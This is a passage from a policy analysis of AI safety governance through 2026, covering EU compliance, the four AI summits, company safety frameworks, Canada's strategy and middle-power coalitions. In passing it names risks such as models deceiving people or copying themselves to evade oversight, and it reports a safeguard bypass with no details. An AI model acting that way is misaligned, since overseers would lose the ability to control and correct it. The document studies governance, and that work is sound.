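Christoph (2026) argues that companies can vary their AI compliance by market. To meet the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that stored and processed data, and then had no reason to run a weaker version elsewhere. But a trained model can stay the same everywhere while only the paperwork differs, so a developer can give European customers full documentation and others the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where the rules might eventually require changes to the model itself. Iradukunda (2025) argues instead that signatories will apply the Code worldwide, because its safety measures all work at the level of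 the model and making a different model for each market would be expensive.

The disagreement depends on how much it costs to offer a less strict version outside Europe, as an invented example shows. Suppose an EU rule requires a model to refuse certain biology questions, and the stricter model loses €5 million a year in sales outside Europe. If keeping a second, less strict model for other markets would cost €20 million a year in extra testing and computing, the developer will sell the strict model everywhere. But if the safeguard is a separate filter that costs €1 million a year to switch off outside Europe, the developer saves €4 million a year by switching it off there.

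Only some of the Code's measures can be limited to Europe. Security against theft cannot, since a thief who copies a model in California has the same model that Europeans use. If testers find a dangerous ability before release, the model has that ability in every country, and a decision not to release it also applies everywhere. Incident reports, documents for customers and some filters are easy to limit to Europe. Iradukunda is therefore probably right about the most important safety measures, provided the Code makes developers do something they would not have done anyway.

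That condition is hard to establish. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each apply one safety framework to their models worldwide, as Iradukunda would expect. But they published the first versions in 2023 and 2024, before the Code existed, and the Code borrowed much from them. California has also required large developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. Developers send their full model reports to the AI Office, not the public, so outsiders cannot easily see whether the Code has added anything. No developer is known to have changed a model worldwide because of it.

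Delayed launches are better documented, but most of the well-known cases involve other laws. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, when it held back its AI features from the EU in 2024. Meta withheld an image-handling model the same year after a dispute over training on Europeans' data. Its licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, also denied EU companies and residents the right to use that release's image-handling models directly. These cases show that companies will treat Europe as a separate market when a rule is burdensome enough.

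Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. The sceptic Anton Leicht, whom Schwab and colleagues cite, goes further and describes the Act as faltering, with repeated delays and politically fragile enforcement. The Omnibus supports his point about delays. The start of enforcement in August counts against his view of the general-purpose chapter, although the Commission has yet to use its strongest powers against an American company.

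Even the rules' direct effect is incomplete. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers were slow to publish the required summaries of their training data. Euractiv found that many summaries were brief and that some developers had published none.

### France's effect and the six questions

| Question | What France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023 | The EU's rules in late 2026 |
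|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | Codes of conduct, with no penalties at first | Yes |
| Does it reach the developer? | Yes | Yes, wherever it is based, if it offers the model in the EU |
| Does it state what passing means? | No | Partly; the Code sets steps and deadlines, but developers set acceptable risk |
| Who checks? | A new body might check model cards | The developer and outside evaluators; the AI Office can test |
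| What happens on failure? | Possible sanctions later | Orders, withdrawal from the market or large fines, none used so far |
| Has it changed anyone's conduct? | It helped narrow the safety duties | Developers signed the Code and answer to the AI Office; no known change to a model |

France's own influence mostly weakened the rules. The government adopted the argument of a company it hoped would succeed, and the final Act dropped the safety duties that Parliament had wanted for smaller models. France then supported the delay to the high-risk rules. This is the clearest case so far of a middle power trying to dilute an AI safety rule to help its own industry.

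France did not get most of what it asked for in 2023, because it needed the agreement of the European Parliament, which wanted binding duties, and of governments that had no company like Mistral to protect. Lancieri and colleagues' phrase "partial capture" describes the French position much better than it describes the Act. Mistral has since signed the full Code, including the safety chapter, which the French government had tried to keep from becoming law in any form. If France had been making its own rules, with the same company and the same ministers, it would probably have ended up with only model cards.

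## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

International AI summits took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in France in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026, and Switzerland is due to host the next. France hosted its summit a year after it accepted binding duties for model developers in the EU's AI Act. Governments wrote the four declarations within 27 months and largely on the same subject, so comparing them shows how the hosts' priorities changed.

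### What governments agreed

Britain called the first summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), also published by the UK government, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or not. About half the text deals with frontier models, and it names cybersecurity, biotechnology and loss of human control as particular concerns.

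A smaller group also discussed testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, but not China, along with companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later.

South Korea and Britain ran the Seoul summit together. President Yoon Suk Yeol's theme was a "safe, innovative, and inclusive" AI ecosystem, according to The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon*. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the three texts that governments agreed. The ministers' statement is the most specific text of the summit series. In it, ministers describe a model as a severe risk if it could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight by deceiving people or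 copying itself without permission. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for these risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. China signed none of the three texts.

The Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published in full, has one short paragraph on trust and safety. In it, governments praised the earlier summits and noted the promises companies had made there. The only risk they named was to the integrity of information, and they did not mention thresholds. China signed, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough on national security.

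At the New Delhi summit almost everyone signed the declaration, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives the total as of 24 February. The text, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), has a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI" that supports voluntary, industry-led measures. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use the words "risk" or "safety".

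| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official title | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Host's stated aim | Safe development of frontier AI | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | AI in the public interest and smaller digital divides | A wider share of AI's benefits |
| Severe risks in the text | About half of it | Eight of the 19 paragraphs in the ministers' statement cover safety | None named | None named |
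| Who signed | 28 countries and the EU | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 91 countries and organisations |
| Who stayed out | No leading AI country | China | United States, United Kingdom | No leading AI country |
| New company commitments | Cooperation with governments on testing | Published frameworks for severe risks | None on severe risks | Data on how people use AI; tests in more languages |
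| Headline investment | None | None | €109 billion for France, €200 billion for Europe | More than $200 billion over two years |

### Did investment push safety out?

The table fits the claim that hosts dropped safety as they used summits to attract investment. The two summits without a headline investment total produced stronger language on severe risks than the two with one. However, there were only four summits, and several things changed between Seoul and Paris, so the pattern cannot show which change mattered.

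It is also unclear why investors would care how strong a declaration is. A declaration that binds nobody costs companies nothing, so France and India had no need to weaken theirs to win investment. Much of the investment pledged in India was also domestic. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the Indian conglomerate Reliance promised $110 billion over seven years and its rival Adani $100 billion by 2035. If both spend at an even pace, they will supply roughly a quarter of the $200 billion that India's electronics minister expected within two years.

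Commercial aims more plausibly affected the agenda. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University described how France had recast the summit around innovation and economic opportunity. Companies and researchers used hotels around the city to present their work on security threats, while the main scientific report on AI risk was discussed in a back room. A host that wants to attract AI development has little reason to open a summit with a session on AI's risks.

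Britain and South Korea, the first two hosts, also wanted economic growth, but they presented safety as a condition for it. At the Seoul summit, a British minister said that managing AI's risks would let countries "seize its transformative potential for economic growth", according to a UK government press release. The Paris and New Delhi texts barely present safety this way.

Donald Trump's return to office is a rival explanation, but American pressure probably reinforced a choice the French government had already made. Governments were already using the name "AI Action Summit" in the Seoul texts of May 2024, six months before Trump's election. In Paris, Vice-President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and The Times reported that Washington had insisted that the statement leave out existential risk (the possibility that AI could destroy humanity), the environment and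 the United Nations. The final statement left out only existential risk, so France was apparently willing to ignore Washington on the other two subjects.

The American position became clearer at the 2026 New Delhi summit, where Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI and urged other countries to build on American technology. The United States then endorsed a declaration that made no demands on American companies.

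Inviting more countries could also explain the change. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that rich countries and their companies have dominated AI rule-making and neglected what poorer countries need. Only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, so ministers there may care more about access than about a model that can copy itself. But Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both the Bletchley declaration and the Seoul ministers' statement, so their presence did not prevent strong language on severe risks. Inviting more countries may have made it harder to agree on details, since China did not join the only set of texts that went into detail.

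Loss of novelty is the weakest explanation. Governments had little reason to repeat the Bletchley warnings every year, but they had not finished the work on thresholds planned in Seoul. Interest had not faded either. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, told Nolan that people had discussed the dangers in the corridors in New Delhi "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this reached the official outcome.

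The hosts' priorities best explain when the summits' focus changed. France changed it before the American government changed, and India went further in the same direction. Investment is a more convincing explanation for France, whose ministers had already tried to protect Mistral by arguing against binding safety duties, than for India, which also wanted to speak for countries with little access to AI.

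### The promises companies made in Seoul

The most concrete promise of the series came from companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the first 16 signatories, which included OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral, the Korean companies Naver and Samsung, and China's Zhipu. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, in which it would:

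- set thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable;
- explain how it would keep its models' risks below them;
- describe what it would do if a model reached one.

In the extreme, the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

Twelve of the 20 signatories published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six that did not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Of the other two, IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on its devices. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that had not kept the promise, including all three Chinese ones. Mistral,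 which is based in Paris, missed the deadline set by the Paris summit, and a year later its chief executive gave a keynote speech at the New Delhi summit.

The quality of the frameworks is a bigger problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere's scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent.

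Stelling and colleagues checked whether the low marks might only mean that the examiners asked for too much. They calculated what a company would score if it matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion. For example, if company A scores 50 and 0 on two equally weighted criteria and company B scores 10 and 60, their averages are 25 and 35, but a company that matched the better score on each would average 55. The actual result was 54 per cent, three times the median, so companies could do much better using methods that other companies already promise to use.

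The scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document would do badly, but writing down thresholds is what the companies promised in Seoul. None of the twelve reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. Companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, although the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

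Several companies also judge their models' risks relative to those of competitors' models. Under this approach, a company could relax a safeguard once a rival released an equally dangerous model without it. If every company did the same, they would race to the bottom whatever governments did.

Signatories could change their frameworks if they gave public reasons, but Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reported that leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but that these still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also advised Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its policy, which METR dates to February 2026.

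Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own AI safety framework. In May 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* named Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 as the most notable companies to have promised outside reviews of their compliance.

The EU's Code of Practice and a Californian law have since given the frameworks some legal weight. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The Californian law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague promises are hard to break.

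### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley Park the governments also backed a report on the state of the science, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, with contributions from 33 countries, as Scholefield and colleagues note. A second came out in 2026, and the team publishes shorter updates between editions.

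The report recommends no policies, which makes it easier for governments with very different laws to support, but it does examine what companies do. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the update of November 2025, cited research showing that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting their models from theft. Weak protection against theft is arguably more serious than weak marking, because a company cannot add safeguards to a stolen copy.

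Researchers and officials still use the report, even though the later hosts showed less interest in its subject. Schwab and colleagues cite the 2026 edition as evidence that models have gained dangerous abilities. The report gives a small country's ministers a reliable account of the risks without having to pay for their own scientific staff.

### The network of safety institutes

The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul also agreed to build a network of their safety institutes. They listed possible joint work, including shared tests, information about models' risks, and monitoring of harms and incidents. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair.

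In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed that the network and the summits could grow into an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Governments would agree on safeguards at the summits, and the agency would later check whether countries complied. The summits have since moved away from safeguards, and the network has no inspectors.

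Its joint tests have the narrower purpose of finding out whether institutes in different countries get the same result when they test the same model. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers examined one of Meta's Llama models. In later exercises, Singapore helped lead tests of AI agents and of models in ten languages.

In a hypothetical case, two institutes send a model the same 200 harmful requests, and the model partly answers 20 of them. One institute counts the partial answers as refusals and reports 10 failures, or 5 per cent. The other counts them as failures and reports 30, or 15 per cent. If both institutes' countries allowed at most 10 per cent, the model would pass in one and fail in the other. The developer could then dismiss the stricter result as a product of the scoring method, so agreed scoring rules would make a future threshold easier to enforce.

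In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Earlier that year Britain had replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the American institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network's new name describes the joint testing its members were already doing, so it probably changed that work very little. The name fits less well with their plan to monitor harms and incidents, on which they have shown less public progress.

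Membership in the network also does not give an institute the right to see a model. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the British institute, although the two countries had founded the network together.

### Did hosting produce more than prestige?

Critics argue that a summit gives its host publicity and the appearance of leadership without requiring any rules. Some policymakers told Nolan that the New Delhi event felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. The companies' two new commitments there, to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, may be useful, but neither deals with severe risks. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, however, said that "any commitments at all" were a good sign and hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

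Supporters reply that the institutes and company frameworks would not exist without the summits, which is partly true. At the Seoul summit, President Yoon promised a South Korean safety institute, which he might not have done if his country had not been hosting. Companies such as Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had not published frameworks before that summit. More than half of the frameworks date from 2025, and several came out in the days around the Paris deadline.

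The claim is weaker for the earliest examples. The British institute grew out of an existing taskforce. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first company policies to September 2023, two months before the Bletchley summit. But the British government was already using the approaching summit to encourage companies to publish their safety policies, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Some frameworks would therefore have existed without the summits, but there would probably have been fewer of them, and they would have come later.

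Companies kept more of their Seoul commitments than governments did. Twelve companies published frameworks, however vague, but the official text of the Paris summit no longer included the ministers' plan for joint thresholds. South Korea is the exception among the hosts, because its parliament made part of the Seoul agenda binding seven months after that summit.

### The six questions

The declarations and the Seoul commitments are not binding. The commitments cover developers directly, including three in China, while the declarations mostly express governments' intentions. Neither defines what counts as passing, because each company sets its own thresholds and the governments never agreed on common ones. Nobody has an official duty to check compliance. METR, the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, whose staff scored the twelve frameworks, check from outside, mostly using what companies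 choose to publish.

A company that breaks a summit promise faces some bad publicity but can still speak at the next summit. The summits led several developers to write frameworks they had not had before, and South Korea passed a law that drew on the Seoul texts. No developer has said that the Seoul commitments made it delay or cancel a model.

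## Canada and the proposal for a coalition of middle powers

In June 2022 Canada became one of the first countries to propose a general law on AI, but its parliament never passed it. By late 2026 the Canadian government was instead asking other countries to agree on joint safety arrangements. In theory, joint rules remove the main problem of regulatory competition, because countries bound by the same strict rule cannot relax it to win business from one another. Supporters and critics disagree about whether a group without the United States could hold together, and whether American developers would obey its rules.

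### Canada's unfinished law

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten the privacy law for Canadian companies. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. The bill left the definition of high-impact to later regulations. A company that broke the act's main duties could have faced a fine of C$10 million or 3 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever was greater. In 2023 the government proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems.

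The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Justin Trudeau, then prime minister, announced his resignation and ended the parliamentary session. It had already been in trouble for years, which the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, blames on a consultation that industry dominated and that excluded workers and civil society. The law professor Michael Geist (2025) instead blamed Canada's slow progress on the fact that responsibility for AI policy was split among several departments, including industry, heritage, justice and public safety.

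The bill died by political accident, but the next government chose not to revive it. Trudeau's industry minister had boasted that Canada might be the first country to introduce AI legislation. Mark Carney replaced Trudeau in March 2025 and appointed Evan Solomon as the first AI minister. Solomon promised not to "over-index" on regulation, according to paNOW, a Saskatchewan news site. That June, he said Canada would not pursue comprehensive regulation alone, as da Mota, Hall and Osborne (2025) noted in *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7*.

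This comes close to openly admitting the political drag effect that Vogel and Kagan described. But Solomon objected to acting alone, and the obvious answer is to act with other countries.

In September 2023, while the bill was in Parliament, the government published a voluntary code for generative AI. Companies that signed it promised to assess risks, test their systems and tell people when they were dealing with AI. Canada's Cohere signed, but the largest American developers did not, so the code did not cover the most capable models. Signatories faced no penalties for breaking it.

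### The "AI for All" strategy

Carney's government launched its national AI strategy in June 2026. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, promises new laws on privacy and online safety, a certification scheme to help people identify trustworthy AI products, and money for Canadian work on technical standards. For the most advanced models, the government plans to "work with frontier AI companies" but proposes no law that would bind them.

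The strategy also gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute C$50 million for tracking risks, research and evaluating models. The government created the institute in November 2024 with an earlier C$50 million, according to *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* (2024) by CIFAR, a research organisation that runs part of the institute's programme. The institute studies advanced AI, tests models jointly with other countries and gives advice, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Its published mandate includes no power to demand a model or order changes to it.

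The strategy devotes much more to commercial aims. It puts C$500 million into a new growth fund for Canadian technology companies, ten times the safety institute's new money, and gives small companies another C$700 million worth of computing power. The growth fund can buy shares in AI companies, so the government could own part of firms whose products it might have to restrict. That is a clearer conflict of interest than the French government had with Mistral.

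The most obvious beneficiary is Cohere, which the strategy calls one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world. Schwab and colleagues do not count it as a frontier company, and its safety framework scored lowest of those that Stelling and colleagues examined. The strategy does not require Cohere to improve its framework as a condition of support.

Still, the government has a commercial reason to care about safety. Only 12 per cent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025, and Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. Ministers want 60 per cent of businesses to use it by 2034, and according to the strategy, people won't adopt tools they consider dangerous. This is a reason to regulate chatbots, privacy and fake images, which customers notice. It is a much weaker reason for rules on whether a model can help someone make a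 weapon, because a shop owner choosing accounting software has no reason to consider that risk.

The strategy also supports LawZero, a non-profit founded in Montreal by Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report. LawZero is trying to build AI that can supervise other companies' AI agents. If it succeeds, Canada would have a safety product to sell, and stricter rules abroad would create customers for it.

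### The American order on Claude Fable 5

The strategy warned that dependence on foreign models could give other countries leverage over Canada, and eight days after the strategy's launch, the United States showed how this could happen.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to approved organisations. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, to bar Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign national, according to Fortune (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees there. DW reported that Anthropic shut off both models for every customer, including Americans, to make sure it complied.

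The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out, so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from Anthropic. A US official confirmed that the order existed. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with certain hacking tasks. The firm described the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic called the flaw narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence.

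The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Amazon's cloud service withdrew the two models in all regions at Anthropic's request, but Anthropic's older models stayed available.

The restriction was brief for some, since Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Mythos 5 in July. But the order had shown that Washington could cut off allied countries without warning. Before the order, Leicht had argued in *The Awareness Gap* that the United States could gain enormous control by attaching conditions to foreign customers' access to its models, though he thought the Trump administration was not yet much inclined to do so.

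Carney drew a lesson from banking, where he had spent much of his career. Before 2008, many banks relied on similar risk models, which failed together. Carney wanted countries to have several sources of AI so that losing one would not stop hospitals or banks from working. The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reports that he said nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. This is an argument for buying or building more models, which would not make any of them safer.

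### Proposals for joint rules

In a speech at Davos in January 2026, Carney called on middle powers to band together against great powers. AI policy specialists applied the idea to safety at a meeting in Ottawa on 16 June, four days after the Fable order. The British High Commission hosted the meeting, and journalists could report what people said but not who said it. According to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*, participants suggested that middle powers, perhaps led by Canada, could create an authority over AI companies separate from the United States and China. The meeting did not produce a government proposal or a draft text.

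The next day, at the G7 summit in France, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a rival coalition, led by the United States, to set AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). BetaKit says Carney reportedly accepted that the United States could lead one. A Brookings piece argued for accepting the companies' offer, provided governments could enforce the resulting standards, since the companies mainly wanted the same rules everywhere.

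Carney has since promoted a "global technology stability board". He compares it to the Financial Stability Board, according to OpenAI's Chris Lehane, whose account of the G7 discussion appears in Hemmadi (2026). The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. It agrees standards for financial regulators and reviews whether countries have adopted them, but it cannot force countries to do so. The United States and China are both members.

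Solomon hosted a meeting of like-minded ministers on 18 September and raised the idea of an international AI safety organisation with his G7 counterparts a few days later (Karadeglija 2026, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). In November Carney raised the subject with China's president, Xi Jinping. He proposed methods of monitoring AI and sharing lessons from incidents (EconoTimes 2026, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*), but Canada's official summary of the talks did not include a mechanism or timetable. On 3 December Solomon said the world needed the board very quickly (Karadeglija 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

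Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to win agreement on Burnham's four guardrails. The G20 includes the United States and China, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both. The Canadian board and the British guardrails are therefore attempts by middle powers to organise an agreement that includes the great powers, rather than true middle-power coalitions. The summits showed how difficult this is, since China signed none of the detailed Seoul texts.

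Smaller partnerships have got further on paper:

- Canada and Britain renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) promises shared information about frontier models, work on compatible standards and possible staff exchanges and joint tests.
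- Canada and Germany launched the Sovereign Technology Alliance in February. They plan to share computing infrastructure and AI models, agree standards for evaluating AI, and open public contracts to each other's companies.
- Canada's strategic partnership with the EU will include AI, alongside defence, clean energy and critical minerals. The Canadian strategy mentions no joint rule for frontier developers.

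None of these partnerships imposes a duty on developers. The German alliance comes closest to giving members something they would lose by leaving, but its main purpose is to reduce dependence on American and Chinese technology.

### What leverage middle powers have

The most powerful lever is the supply of chips. Frontier developers train their models on advanced chips, which manufacturers can't make without machines from ASML in the Netherlands. The Netherlands could refuse to export the machines unless developers accepted safety rules. Leicht takes this option seriously but calls using it "economically suicidal", because a country that cut off the supply would damage one of its own most valuable companies and invite American retaliation. A cutoff would also affect next year's chips more than the models people already use.

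Data centres give a government milder leverage, since it controls the land, electricity and permits they need. Canada has a clean power grid and a cold climate that makes computers cheaper to cool. A coalition could agree to host only developers that met its safety rules. But Canada's strategy presents these advantages as reasons to invest, and other middle powers are competing for the same data centres. As electricity becomes scarcer, a host with some to spare may be able to ask more of developers.

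The EU already uses access to its market as leverage. If many countries restricted sales of unsafe models, developers would have to recover their costs mostly at home, and investors might become less willing to fund the next model. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that middle powers have more of this kind of leverage than they use. Competition law, consumer protection, labour law and conditions in public contracts already apply to AI companies, and governments could attach similar conditions to trade agreements. These powers are better suited to regulating unfair hiring software or deceptive chatbots than to regulating a model that can hack.

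Companies have noticed these powers too. The centre cites a study that found ten American technology lobby groups had sent US trade negotiators 260 complaints about foreign rules. The complaints covered more than 40 countries, and Canada was among the most frequent targets.

The last lever is expertise in testing. Developers value the findings of Britain's institute, and Canada has many leading AI researchers, but testers need access to developers' models. At a Senate hearing, a senator asked Solomon whether Canadian agencies could join Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with Mythos. Solomon replied that he had met the company's leaders that morning and had raised both Glasswing and questions about safety and protecting children, according to the Senate of Canada. Canada is badly placed to threaten Anthropic with a ban while it needs the company's best model to protect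 its own computers.

### When a joint rule would hold

In the earlier example of market-based rules, a developer would leave a country where it earned 8 a year rather than pay 10 to comply. Suppose five such countries adopt one rule and accept the same test results. The developer now earns 40 across the five and pays 10 once, so it complies and keeps 30. If the countries instead wrote five separate rules, each with its own tests costing 10, compliance would cost 50 and the developer would leave all five.

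Now suppose the rule is worth 3 a year to each country because it prevents some harm there, and the developer offers investment to any country that drops it. The developer would save 10 a year if the rule disappeared, so it will not pay more than 10 in total. It has to win over four of the five countries, because the fifth, alone with a market of 8, would then have to drop the rule or lose the product. Each of the four wants more than 3 to drop the rule, so together they want more than 12. That is more than the developer would save, so the joint rule holds.

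One country can gain by defecting if the rule protects everyone, including people outside the coalition. Security against theft works this way, because the developer guards one model for the whole world. A country that leaves therefore stays protected as long as two others remain, since their market of 16 is still worth the cost of complying. Three countries could each leave in return for a token investment. The fourth would lose its protection by leaving, so it would ask for a little over 3. The developer could break up the coalition for not much more than 3 a year and save 10.

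Members can prevent this by giving one another benefits that a country loses when it leaves. If shared test results and access to each other's public contracts were worth 2 a year to each member, the first three would each want more than 2 to leave and the fourth more than 5. The total would be more than 11, so the developer would give up.

Like the developer, the American government might try to break up the coalition. It can threaten tariffs or delay access to the next model. If that cost each country 20 a year, no benefit in this example would be large enough to keep a member in. The coalition could then survive only if its members expected Washington to leave them alone or had other models to use. Carney's wish to diversify therefore matters more to joint safety rules than it first seems to.

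A member could also stay in the coalition but weaken enforcement, keeping the rule in law while giving the regulator too few staff. This is roughly what happened to data protection in Ireland, whatever the motive. A coalition would need a common enforcer, as the EU has for general-purpose models, or at least a right for members to inspect one another's work. The Financial Stability Board's reviews are a weak version of such inspections.

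### Leicht's case against trying

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht, who writes on AI and geopolitics, argues that middle powers should stop trying to control how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He gives several reasons. A developer can ask the US government for relief when a foreign rule becomes a serious burden. Laws such as the GDPR spread while politicians were paying little attention, but AI now gets a great deal of attention. Members of a coalition that threatened the United States would have much to gain by defecting. Leicht also says that trying to control these companies makes safety look like a foreign scheme to American voters and like a sacrifice of the national interest to everyone else.

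He thinks governments should concentrate on deployment, meaning how people and businesses use AI within their own borders. They could strengthen defences against AI-assisted crime and attacks, prepare for lost jobs and tax revenue, and plan for secure access to models. A middle power can do these things without anyone's permission. He expects misuse to hit middle powers early because their populations are rich and their governments are slow to respond.

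Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) takes the opposite view of cooperation and says other middle powers increasingly see the need for it. But it later argues that Britain needs Washington and Beijing, which concedes much of Leicht's point. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives argues that coordination is the best answer to lobbyists who play governments off against each other. It also warns that countries would undo the benefit if they weakened their rules at home while aligning them abroad. Its main example is Canada's failure to pass an AI law.

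At the Ottawa meeting, an advocate who had visited California gave a different reply, saying that many people working on frontier models were "very concerned" and wanted middle powers to step up because they did not trust the American government. This account is second-hand and anonymous, and it leaves out that the companies' chief executives asked for American leadership at the G7 that week.

The events of 2026 give each side some support. The Fable order and the White House's later request to withhold models from Britain's institute fit Leicht's view of who holds power. But EU enforcement began on schedule in August, and Leicht himself accepts that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice is an effective tool. He predicts that enforcement will fail once it becomes burdensome, which the Commission has not yet tested.

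Focusing on deployment also has limits, because better defences will not help much if a developer loses control of a model during training, and a country cannot regulate the use of a model that Washington has switched off. The two approaches also overlap more than Leicht suggests. Britain's proposed cyber amendment is meant to secure the deployment of AI in hospitals and power companies, but it would also involve inspecting the developers that supply them. Leicht's strongest point may be that middle powers could influence development again if they first became stronger. A coalition with its own computing power and good defences would have more to bargain with.

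### The Council of Europe convention

Governments have already negotiated one binding treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted it in May 2024 after talks that also included Canada, Japan and the United States. The EU, Britain, the United States, Norway and several smaller countries signed when it opened for signature in September 2024, and Canada and Japan signed the following February. A country must also ratify the convention to be bound by it. The convention needed five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to take effect.

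Countries that ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have ways to assess and reduce risks, tell people when they are dealing with an AI system where appropriate, and let people challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. They must also consider whether to ban some uses.

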